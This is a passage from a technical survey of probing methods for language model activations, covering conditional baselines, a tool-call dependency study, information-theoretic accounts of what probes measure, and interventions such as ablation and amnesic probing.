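A positive score doesn't prove that the activation contains context either. A word's last letter doesn't depend on context, but a linear probe can't read it perfectly from the embedding. If a later layer makes the letter easier to decode, conditional probing will measure new usable information in that layer. To isolate context, a researcher could set $B$ to the activation from running the word through the model by itself, ideally at the same layer.

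More generally, $B$ can be anything a researcher wants to rule out. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends using as the floor whatever information suits the scientific question, instead of automatically using another layer. It pairs this floor with a ceiling, the best prediction that the full input supports. In a decoder, the ceiling matters for labels that depend on later words. If the floor is 60% and the text so far allows at most 70%, a probe that scores 69% has achieved nearly all the possible improvement over the floor.

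### Dependencies between tool calls

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, May 2026) used most of these baselines together to study dependencies between tool calls, a feature quite unlike part of speech. Sun and Kazakov ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop, where it could call external functions, or tools, to look up customers and change orders. One call depends on another if it uses that call's output, as when the model looks up a customer's number and then uses it to find an order.

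The researchers labelled a pair of calls positive when a string of at least four characters from the first call's output reappeared in the second call's arguments. The dataset had 1,129 pairs from 105 conversations, and 286 of the pairs were positive. A linear probe predicted each pair's label from the activations just after each call, averaged over seven layers. The researchers held out each conversation in turn.

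Tool calls follow a routine, so their order alone predicts many of the links. One baseline therefore used five numbers describing the two calls' positions and the conversation's length. Another added the tool names and the overlap between one call's output and the next call's arguments.

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position (5 numbers) | 0.792 |
| Position, tool names and text overlap (36 numbers) | 0.830 |
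| Activations with random weights, and position | 0.738 |
| Trained activations, and position | 0.869 |

After conditioning on position, the trained activations contribute 0.0775 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.127). This is much smaller than the difference between 0.87 and the mean AUROC of 0.491 with random labels, so a reader who saw only the random-label control might credit the model with too much of that difference.

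The same activations from a network with random weights lowered the score by 0.053. Exact conditional V-information can't be negative, so the drop probably reflects overfitting. The probe had 10,240 activation entries and only about 1,100 examples, and the useless entries obscured some of the signal from the five useful ones. Overfitting presumably lowers the score for the trained network's activations by a similar amount, in which case 0.0775 is an underestimate. Sun and Kazakov also report the difference between the two networks, 0.131, as the contribution of training, which corrects for overfitting if its effect is the same in both.

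Without the position features, the random network still reached 0.755. Its embedding layer alone scored 0.533, close to chance, so the researchers attribute the signal to position information that the architecture spreads through the layers. Here too, an untrained network did well for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the text.

The embedding layer of the trained network had an AUROC of 0.205. Sun and Kazakov treat this as 0.795 with the sign reversed and conclude that the layer already carries information about the links. This conclusion is doubtful because reversing the sign requires the test labels. A held-out score so far below chance may instead come from a systematic difference between the training and test sets.

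The trained activations alone scored 0.039 higher than the 36 surface features, with an interval of 0.012 to 0.063. Adding those features to the activations raised the score by only 0.001, so the activations seem to contain nearly all the useful information in the features. The labels come from a text-matching rule, so a program that applied the same rule would get every label right. Sun and Kazakov therefore go too far in calling the surface baseline a ceiling on what the text can supply. The comparison shows only that the activations were more useful to the probe than these 36 features.

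The study also used stricter labels, counting a link only when an identifier from one call reappeared in an identifier field of another. With these labels, position predicted the links less well (AUROC 0.658) and the contribution of the activations rose to 0.289, so the larger gain came partly from a weaker baseline.

The same dependence appeared across datasets when the probes predicted indirect links, in which one call supplies another through an intermediate call. The gain over position was about 0.16 on the shop tasks and ToolHop, where position alone scored 0.82 and 0.81 respectively. It was 0.06 on ComplexFuncBench, where position scored 0.87, and slightly negative on TaskBench, where position scored 0.89. Some of this decline is arithmetic, since a baseline of 0.89 limits the gain to 0.11. These figures also compare activations alone with position alone, as baselined probing does.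 The TaskBench result therefore shows that the activations predicted the links no better than call order did, but a probe given both could still have outperformed one given only call order.

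## Theoretical arguments about what a probe measures

Researchers disagree about whether a probe should measure how much information an activation contains about a label or how easily a classifier can use that information. Hewitt and Liang favour probes that do badly on random labels, while Pimentel and colleagues favour whichever probe predicts the real labels best, however complex it is.

### Probing as estimating mutual information

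Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as an attempt to estimate *mutual information*, the amount by which an ideal predictor's uncertainty about the label $Y$ falls when it receives the activation $h$:

$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h).$$

Nobody can compute $H(Y \mid h)$ directly, because that would require the true probability of every label for every activation. A probe $q$ provides an upper limit. Its average loss on new data is

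$$H_q(Y \mid h) = H(Y \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big],$$

where the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

$$I(Y;h) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid h).$$

In the English data, for example, the part-of-speech labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the label. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would give a lower bound of only 3.11 bits. The higher bound is closer to the true value, so the best-scoring probe always gives the best estimate.

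On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activation contains the information or the probe has "just learned the task". A probe's expected loss on new data can't be lower than $H(Y \mid h)$, so the probe can't succeed by using information that the activation lacks.

The same theory leads to an awkward conclusion. A network computes its activations from the text, and by the *data-processing inequality*, no computation can add information about the label. If different sentences always produce different activations, the network hasn't lost anything either, because someone could in principle work back from the activation to the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues argue that two sentences would almost never share an activation. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. (For a decoder, the comparison is with the text up to the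 probed token.)

The argument also applies to an untrained network, as long as the network gives different sentences different activations. Mutual information therefore can't show what training contributed or distinguish one contextual layer from another. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language, not about the representation.

### Control functions in eleven languages

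They also propose an alternative to control tasks. A *control function* $c$ keeps the real labels but replaces the activation with something less informative. In their experiments, it identifies the word and returns a fixed vector for it. The *gain* is the information lost in this step:

$$G = I(Y;h) - I(Y;c(h)) = I(Y;h \mid c(h)).$$

The researchers estimate it by training one probe on each input and subtracting the losses. Hewitt and colleagues point out that in practice this is the same as baselined probing.

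Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table gives some of the results in bits and also shows the gain as a share of the labels' entropy.

| Labels and language | Entropy | Loss with fastText | Loss with BERT | Gain |
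|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Grammatical relation, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Grammatical relation, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8%. For grammatical relations (dependency labels), it beat fastText in all eleven, by at most 12.2%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline.

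The percentages understate BERT's contribution because they include the uncertainty that the word alone removes. In English, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the grammatical relation, and BERT removed 0.55 bits of that. For English parts of speech, BERT removed about two fifths of the uncertainty that fastText left.

The negative gains are more revealing, because the true gain can't be negative when the activation identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. Two details of the set-up may also have favoured fastText in languages such as Turkish and Finnish, where word endings carry much of the grammar. FastText builds its vectors partly from fragments of spelling, and the researchers averaged BERT's vectors for the pieces of each word, which can obscure the ending. Whatever the cause, the experiment measured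 how well certain probes could use the two kinds of vector, not how much information the vectors contained.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's original question. They rearranged the equation for the probe's loss:

$$H_q(Y \mid h) = H(Y) - I(Y;h) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

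A low loss can come from high mutual information or from a probe that fits well, so they conclude that the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task is valid. This distinction matters for comparisons. If a probe does better on layer 5 than on layer 8, layer 5 may contain more information, or the probe may fit it better. But a perfect fit only brings the last term down to zero and can't compensate for missing information, so Pimentel and colleagues are right on this point.

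Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. When both use loss instead of accuracy, their errors as estimates of information differ only by constants. The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This would be true of labels shuffled across all tokens, but Hewitt and Liang give each word type one random label, and an activation normally identifies the word. If $C$ is that label, then $H(C \mid h)$ is close to zero, and the difference in loss becomes

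$$H_q(C \mid h) - H_q(Y \mid h) \approx \mathrm{KL}_C - H_q(Y \mid h),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_C$ is the probe's misfit on the random labels. Selectivity then depends on how badly the probe memorises, whereas gain depends on what context adds to the word.

Their experiment doesn't establish that the two criteria agree, either. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion was no better, at 0.06–0.18. But all of these correlations are weak, which suggests that even switching from accuracy to loss can change which probe a researcher selects.

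### Ease of extraction

Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong goal because it doesn't account for the work needed to extract the information. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the plain version, but the plain version is more useful. Similarly, BERT's layers may make a part of speech easier to predict even though they add no information to the sentence.

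Suppose a linear probe is trained to recognise articles about sport from word counts. On plain text, it can learn that "goal" and "striker" indicate sport. If a strong cipher turns each article into a random-looking string, a linear probe on character counts will do no better than chance on new articles. The mutual information between the articles and their topics is unchanged, so the example supports the reply.

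How easily information can be extracted depends on who or what is extracting it. If a simple cipher replaces each word in an article with its own fixed number, so that every "goal" becomes 4817, a person can no longer read the article. But a linear probe trained on counts of the numbers will score exactly as well as one trained on counts of the words, because only the names of its inputs have changed. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family in V-information as a hypothesis about the form of the relationship between activation and label.

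This largely resolves the dispute over simple probes, because the right probe depends on the question. When the question calls for a linear probe, Pimentel and colleagues' rule still applies among linear probes, so the one with the lowest expected loss gives the best estimate of V-information. Weakening it to increase selectivity would make that estimate worse.

For a language model, the most relevant question is whether the rest of the model can use the information in an activation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes between the information an activation carries and the information the model can exploit, and treats probing as a test of both. Inferring from a probe that the model can exploit the information also requires assuming that later layers can compute something like the probe's function. This is plausible for a linear probe, since layers typically begin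 with linear operations, but less so for a large MLP trained on a million labels.

Pimentel himself later revised the theory. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, observe that the original analysis assumed unlimited data and computation, in which case nobody would need a pretrained model. Their alternative measures what a learner can extract after $N$ labelled examples:

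$$I_N(h \to Y) = H_N(Y) - H_N(Y \mid h).$$

$H_N(Y)$ is the average loss on new tokens of a learner that ignores the activation, and $H_N(Y \mid h)$ is the loss of one that uses it. Processing a text can increase the difference $H_N(Y) - H_N(Y \mid h)$. The difference can also be negative, as it was when learners that used BERT's activations overfitted on very few examples and did worse than learners that used only the frequency of each label.

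As $N$ grows, the measure converges to mutual information if the learner can represent the true relationship, and to V-information if it can't. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) also defines the goal of probing as measuring extractable information, which it quantifies with V-information. The remaining disagreement is whether the measure should depend on the amount of training data.

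### Description length

Description-length probing makes the amount of data, or the complexity of the probe, part of the score. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe, the cost would be

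$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q(y_i \mid h_i),$$

so confident, correct predictions save bits. Bob doesn't have the probe, however, and its cost has to count as well.

The *online code* includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with no model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels:

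$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 q_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, and $t_S = n$.

Take 16 tokens, each a noun or a verb, and compare the real labels with random ones. Suppose for simplicity that the probe gives the correct label the same probability throughout a block:

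| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Probability, real | Bits, real | Probability, random | Bits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Total | | | 4.2 | | 9.5 |

Sending all the labels without a probe would take 16 bits. A probe trained on all 16 tokens might fit both sets of labels perfectly, but the real labels have a much shorter code because the probe learns their pattern sooner.

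The *variational code* directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe. A sender transmits the probe's weights, each at a precision that depends on how much it matters, and then the labels. Training minimises the combined length and removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers and about 950,000 training labels. Code lengths are in kilobits.

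| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random | Variational code, real / random | Online code, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

In layer 1, the accuracies for the real and random labels differ by only 5.6 points, but the variational code for the random labels is more than five times as long (470 kilobits against 85). Much of the difference in length comes from the bits needed to describe the probe. Each of the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units. After pruning, 55 and 35 units remained for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

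At the embedding layer, accuracy is higher for the random labels, but code length is still shorter for the real ones. Voita and Titov call accuracy "wrong" here, which is too strong. Random labels never depend on context, so they are more predictable from the embedding once the probe has memorised them. Accuracy measures only the probe's final performance, while code length also reflects the effort needed to reach it.

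Code length can also distinguish tasks on which a probe is equally accurate. In the earlier example of tokens made of digits, a linear probe on embeddings could fit both the real and the random labels perfectly, so selectivity was zero. The real labels would still have a shorter code, because after training on a few numbers the probe would start to classify new ones correctly. For a rare feature, the probe's code length should be compared with that of a code based on the label frequencies. If 3% of tokens consist of digits, such a code needs only 0.19 bits per token, while a uniform code needs 1. Compared with the uniform code, a probe can therefore appear to compress the labels fivefold just by learning that digits are rare.

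The method doesn't isolate what the language model learned, because random layers can also shorten the code. With random layers above ELMo's trained embeddings, the variational code for parts of speech (on a different dataset) fell from 483 kilobits at the embeddings to 273, compared with 209 at the trained first layer. The variational and online codes can also disagree. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code on ELMo's second layer was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3), but the online code was shorter (55 against 65).

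Voita and Titov found that code length was much more stable than accuracy across ten probe settings and random seeds. A researcher still has to choose a type of probe, and Hewitt and colleagues compare the complexity penalty to the choice of a probe family in V-information.

### Why predicting tokens might separate classes linearly

None of these measures explains why a linear probe should work at all. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, derives an explanation from the last step of a language model. The model turns a context $X$ into a vector $z$ and gives each possible token $v$ the probability

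$$\hat p(v \mid X) = \frac{e^{E_v \cdot z}}{\sum_{u} e^{E_u \cdot z}},$$

where $E_v$ is a learned vector for the token. Wang proves that if the predictions are accurate and the tokens are common enough, tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Intuitively, the model has to raise and lower their probabilities together.

Now take a class such as place names. The evidence that the next token belongs to class $k$ is the total probability of the class's typical tokens, each weighted by how strongly it indicates the class. If their vectors are all close to a common vector $\bar E_k$, then

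$$\log(\text{evidence for } k) \approx \bar E_k \cdot z + a_k - \log Z(X),$$

where $a_k$ is a constant and $Z(X)$ is the sum in the denominator above. $Z(X)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when a classifier compares them. What remains is linear in $z$, and a linear probe can use it.

Wang turns this into a bound on how much worse a linear probe trained on $n$ labels can be than the best possible classifier that sees the context:

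$$\text{excess error} \le C\left(\frac{c_1}{n} + \frac{2\epsilon}{\rho} + \frac{D^4B^4}{16} + c_2\delta\right)^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the language model's prediction error, $\rho$ is the smallest total class evidence in any context, $D$ limits the distance between the vectors of a class's typical tokens, and $B$ limits the length of $z$. The term $\delta$ measures the mismatch between the class evidence and the actual labels, and $\beta$ is larger when near-ties between classes are rarer. Adding labelled examples reduces only the first term. The other three terms set a floor that depends on the language model and the feature.

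The central assumption is that the tokens typical of a class occur in similar contexts. This is reasonable for place names and, more loosely, for nouns. It fails for "starts with s", since "snake" and "suddenly" have little in common except their spelling. The theory therefore does not explain why linear probes for first letters work.

The theory also differs from most token-level probing in that the vector $z$ excludes the token being classified. In a decoder, $z$ therefore belongs to the position before that token. The result helps to explain why a linear probe on "travelled to" could predict that a place name comes next, but not why a probe on the activation for "Jordan" can identify "Jordan" as a place. It also applies directly only to the final vector, which the network uses for prediction. Lee and colleagues note the same restriction in an earlier formal account of linear representations.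 Wang's simulation used an artificial language of 48 tokens, designed so that each group of three shares the same contexts. It therefore illustrates the theory but doesn't test whether natural language meets the assumptions.

The architecture can also create linear separability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a toy model that receives pairs $(x, y)$, where a pair is true if $y$ is the correct answer for $x$. It proves that, in general, no linear classifier can separate the true pairs from the false ones before *layer normalization*, which rescales each vector to a standard size. Afterwards, one direction is enough. If one component of a vector $v$ is 1 for every input, dividing by the vector's length turns that component into $1/\lVert v \rVert$, which differs between true and false pairs when their vectors differ in length. A probe's score can therefore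 jump between two points in a network even though rescaling adds no information about the input.

### Probes constructed from words and their roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from a hypothesis about how activations are structured. They suppose that a sentence consists of *fillers*, such as words, bound to *roles*, such as subject and object. Each filler has a vector $f_i$, each role a vector $r_i$, and the sentence is a sum of their products, a *tensor product representation*:

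$$M = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top, \qquad h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}(M) + b.$$

The function $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the entries of the matrix $M$ as one long vector, and $W$ and $b$ map it to the activation.

Suppose that "actor" is $(1,2)$, "chef" is $(3,1)$, the subject role is $(1,0)$ and the object role is $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, "the actor will see the chef" becomes

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

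Multiplying $M$ by $(1,0)^\top$ gives $(1,2)$, the vector for "actor", and multiplying it by $(0,1)^\top$ gives the vector for "chef". Swapping the two nouns swaps the columns of $M$. Adding the word vectors would instead give both sentences the same vector, $(4,3)$.

A probe for the subject can therefore approximately invert $W$ to recover $M$, multiply $M$ by the vector that picks out the subject, and compare the result with each word's vector. These steps are all linear, so together they form an ordinary linear probe. A probe for the object uses the same word vectors and differs only in the vector that picks out the role, so separately trained probes for subject and object may rely on the same representation of each word.

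Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to vectors for 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. On sentence vectors from ModernBERT, the constructed probe identified the subject with 89.6% accuracy, and a trained probe with 99.3%. On EmbeddingGemma, both were above 99.8%. The constructed probes depended on labels even though nobody trained them as classifiers, because the fitting procedure used the subject, verb and object of every training sentence. All the sentences had the same form, so the results don't show that the account works for ordinary text. In three large language models, the structure explained only 64–74% of the variation in the activations at the full stop.

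Their experiments with small networks show that a failed linear probe can be misleading. A recurrent network learned to reverse sequences of six tokens without errors, and the fitted structure explained 93% of the variation in its final state. With that state replaced by the fitted version, the network still reversed 99.96% of the sequences correctly. Yet a trained linear probe identified the first input token only 58.7% of the time, and the constructed probe 57.3%. The network combined features almost linearly, and the rest of the network could recover the token, but a linear probe often could not.

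### What the accounts allow a researcher to claim

Suppose that a linear probe distinguishes nouns from verbs in a balanced dataset, so the labels have an entropy of 1 bit, and that its loss on a large held-out set is 0.2 bits. The accounts support different claims about it:

| Account | Claim it supports | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | The activation contains at least 0.8 bits about the label | Whether the network made the label any easier to predict than it was from the text |
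| V-information | A linear classifier can extract at least 0.8 bits | How much of this comes from the word alone, unless the researcher conditions on it |
| Description length | If the code is much shorter than for random word labels, the real labels follow a pattern that is easier to learn | Whether training the language model produced the pattern |
| Token prediction (Wang) | If the vector comes from the position before the word, at the end of the network, shared contexts can explain the probe's success | Why probes work on the word's own activation or in earlier layers |
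| Fillers and roles (Zhang and McCoy) | Nothing yet; if a probe constructed from fitted fillers and roles did as well, the activation would be consistent with that structure | Whether the structure extends beyond the sentences used to fit it |

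## Interventions and training histories: whether decoded features are used

A linear probe can read a direction in the activations that later layers don't use. Suppose an activation has two entries, the second is 1 for tokens containing a digit and 0 for all others, and every later layer multiplies it by zero. A probe will detect digits perfectly, but changing that entry won't affect the model's output. More generally, suppose later layers depend on the activation $h$ only through $u \cdot h$, where $u$ is a fixed vector. Moving $h$ a distance $c$ along the probe's unit direction $\hat w$ changes this quantity by $c\,(u \cdot \hat w)$, which is zero if $u$ and $\hat w$ are perpendicular, however accurate the probe is.

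To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the activations, the training data or the input and measure the effect. They also compare probe scores with the model's behaviour during or at the end of training.

### Setting neurons to zero

*Ablation* sets part of an activation to a fixed value, usually zero, and measures the effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons by probing averaged activations, then set one neuron at a time to zero for every token and measured the change in the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token). Ablating one French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% per sequence, while ablating one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%.

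The 8% increase in loss is evidence that the model uses the feature, which a probe can't provide. If the neuron had responded to French without affecting anything else, ablating it would not have changed the loss. The 0.2% increase is harder to interpret because the larger model has more than 40 times as many neurons, so many others may carry the same information. Ablating one component measures how well the model can do without that component, which may be very different from how much the model relies on the feature.

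Ablating an activation by setting it to zero can also give misleading results. If the activation is never normally near zero, ablation may produce a state unlike anything in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the labelled feature. Zero is a reasonable choice for a French neuron because its value is already close to zero on other languages.

Gurnee and colleagues prompted models with solved examples to classify people by gender, by occupation and by whether they were alive. Ablating individual neurons that predicted these facts had very little effect. The researchers suggest that an earlier layer had already computed the fact and the neuron only responded to it, or that other neurons carried the same information. Under the second explanation, the neuron may still contribute to the answer. Ablating many of the predictive neurons at once would help to distinguish the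 two explanations.

A neuron's output weights provide another check. Multiplying them by the *unembedding matrix*, which converts the final activation into a score for every token, gives the neuron's direct effect on the next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons active on sentence-ending punctuation raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lower-case ones. The lower-case tokens whose scores rose most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that these neurons also help predict what follows a full stop in a web address. The calculation leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

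### Removing a feature's directions

Ablating neurons one at a time can't remove a feature that is spread across thousands of them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead removed the directions that linear probes had found. For one probe with weights $w$, they replaced each activation with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w,$$

which leaves $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every token.

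The invented digit probe from the first section, with $w = (2, -1)$, shows why removing a probe's direction once may not be enough. The removal moves the activation for "42" from $(2.0, 0.5)$ to $(0.6, 1.2)$ and moves "seven" to the same point. The old probe now gives every token the same score. But "7" has moved to $(0.7, 1.4)$, farther out than the other three, so a new probe could pick it out and label three of the four tokens correctly.

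Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the process, training a new probe on the reduced activations and removing its directions each time, until a linear classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called *iterative nullspace projection*.

Removing directions from an activation damages it even if those directions have nothing to do with the feature. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. They tested both kinds of removal on the final layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 entries, and measured how often BERT predicted the right word. In the results below, a mask hid the word, so BERT had to infer it from the context. Without any removal, its accuracy was 57–58%.

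| Feature | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, feature removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 11.4% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3% | 13.2% | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4% | 31.8% | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named entities | 90.7% | 86.1% | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
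| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The 12-tag result is the clearest evidence that BERT uses a decoded feature. Removing part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 24 points, ten times as much as removing random directions. The start of a phrase was about as easy to decode, but removing it lowered accuracy by less than one point. BERT's final layer therefore contains information about phrase boundaries that hardly affects which word BERT predicts. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used this information in earlier layers. When they removed the end-of-phrase feature from each layer in turn, accuracy fell most at layer 6.

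The result for grammatical relations is uninformative because the count of 820 directions exceeds the number of entries in the activation, so both procedures had removed everything. When BERT could see the word, removing 738 directions for grammatical relations reduced its accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, and removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%. Nearly all the loss therefore came from the number of directions removed, although Elazar and colleagues conclude that information about grammatical relations is important for word prediction.

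BERT's errors provide stronger evidence about part of speech. Removing the 12-tag feature reduced BERT's accuracy on hidden determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, compared with 83.5% after random removal. Accuracy on nouns fell less, from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "final" instead of "a". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal.

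A probe can also rely on properties that correlate with the label, such as a word's position in the sentence, and the procedure removes those too. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by adding the true label back as a trainable vector of 32 numbers and retraining the output layer. They call this control "selectivity", but it does not use random word labels. For the 12 tags, accuracy recovered to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. The original BERT was not given the true label, so a recovery this large could hide the loss of other information.

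Finally, the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may be able to rebuild the feature from what remains. When the words in BERT's input were not masked, removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6–13 points, compared with 17–46 points when it was removed in the second half of the network. If removing a feature from an early layer has little effect on the output, the model may still use that feature, because later layers may have rebuilt it.

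### Training on data where a feature never varies

If a feature never varies in the training data, it can't help a model distinguish one answer from another. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on such data and then tested whether the feature was still decodable. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained one model on these pairs and another on a random sample of the same size, then trained small non-linear probes to predict tense from the models' sentence vectors. They did the same for whether the subject was singular and whether the object was singular.

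The table gives probe accuracy for a model that averages the outputs of an LSTM run in both directions. Guessing gives 50%.

| Feature | GloVe embeddings, feature varied | GloVe embeddings, feature constant | Random embeddings, feature varied | Random embeddings, feature constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
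| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Whether the feature varied in training made almost no difference to how well probes could decode it. Much of the information came from the GloVe word embeddings, which were trained separately on other text. But probes could decode features above chance even from models that started with random embeddings. The probes' training and test sets shared no target words, so memorised labels can't explain this.

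Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task that depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe predicted whether a string contained "c" well above chance, although this was irrelevant to the task. Smaller representations contained less of this information.

The study did not fully control tense in real sentences. The rule for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, and verbs in subordinate clauses have their own tenses, so tense may still have been somewhat useful for the task. The study also used small models trained to make a single decision. Language models are trained to predict the next word, and almost every feature of a text is useful for that somewhere. No natural corpus makes part of speech irrelevant, for example. The experiment therefore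 shows that models don't always use features that can be decoded from them, but it doesn't show that any particular feature of a language model is unused.

### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

A detector for a context-dependent feature may instead be responding to a few typical words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for sparse-autoencoder latents that seemed to respond to reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into web text. Some versions used short sequences or included the words that usually came before the token.

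They measured the effect by Cohen's $d$, the difference in average activation divided by the standard deviation. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to the inserted tokens alone, counting effects as small as $d = 0.2$. They classified each latent by its strongest response to any of several kinds of insertion, which makes a positive result more likely. But large effects were also common, with 23–66% of the latents reaching $d = 0.8$ in the 14 combinations involving their three main models.

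Sparsity may help explain the result. This kind of autoencoder is penalised for each component it uses, which removes weak components. Suppose a reasoning text has a cue such as "wait" with strength 1, and everything else about the reasoning has a total strength of 1 spread over 100 directions. Each of those directions then has a typical strength of about 0.1. If the penalty subtracts 0.3 from every component and sets smaller ones to zero, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7 and almost everything else becomes zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised autoencoder. An ordinary linear probe has no such penalty, but it can still learn the cue if the cue separates its positive and negative samples.

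The researchers used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. For each latent, Gemini wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the latent, and paraphrased reasoning text to keep the latent inactive. None of the latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to set phrases such as "Let's break down". However, the standard was very strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also made the final judgement. The French neuron of Gurnee and colleagues, which responds to French names in English text, might fail a similar test.

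Token insertion shows what activates a detector, but not what the model does with the signal. A latent that responds only to "wait" could still influence how the model continues. When Ma and colleagues strengthened three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B, the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The latents' directions affected the output, but an equally strong push in a random direction might have too.

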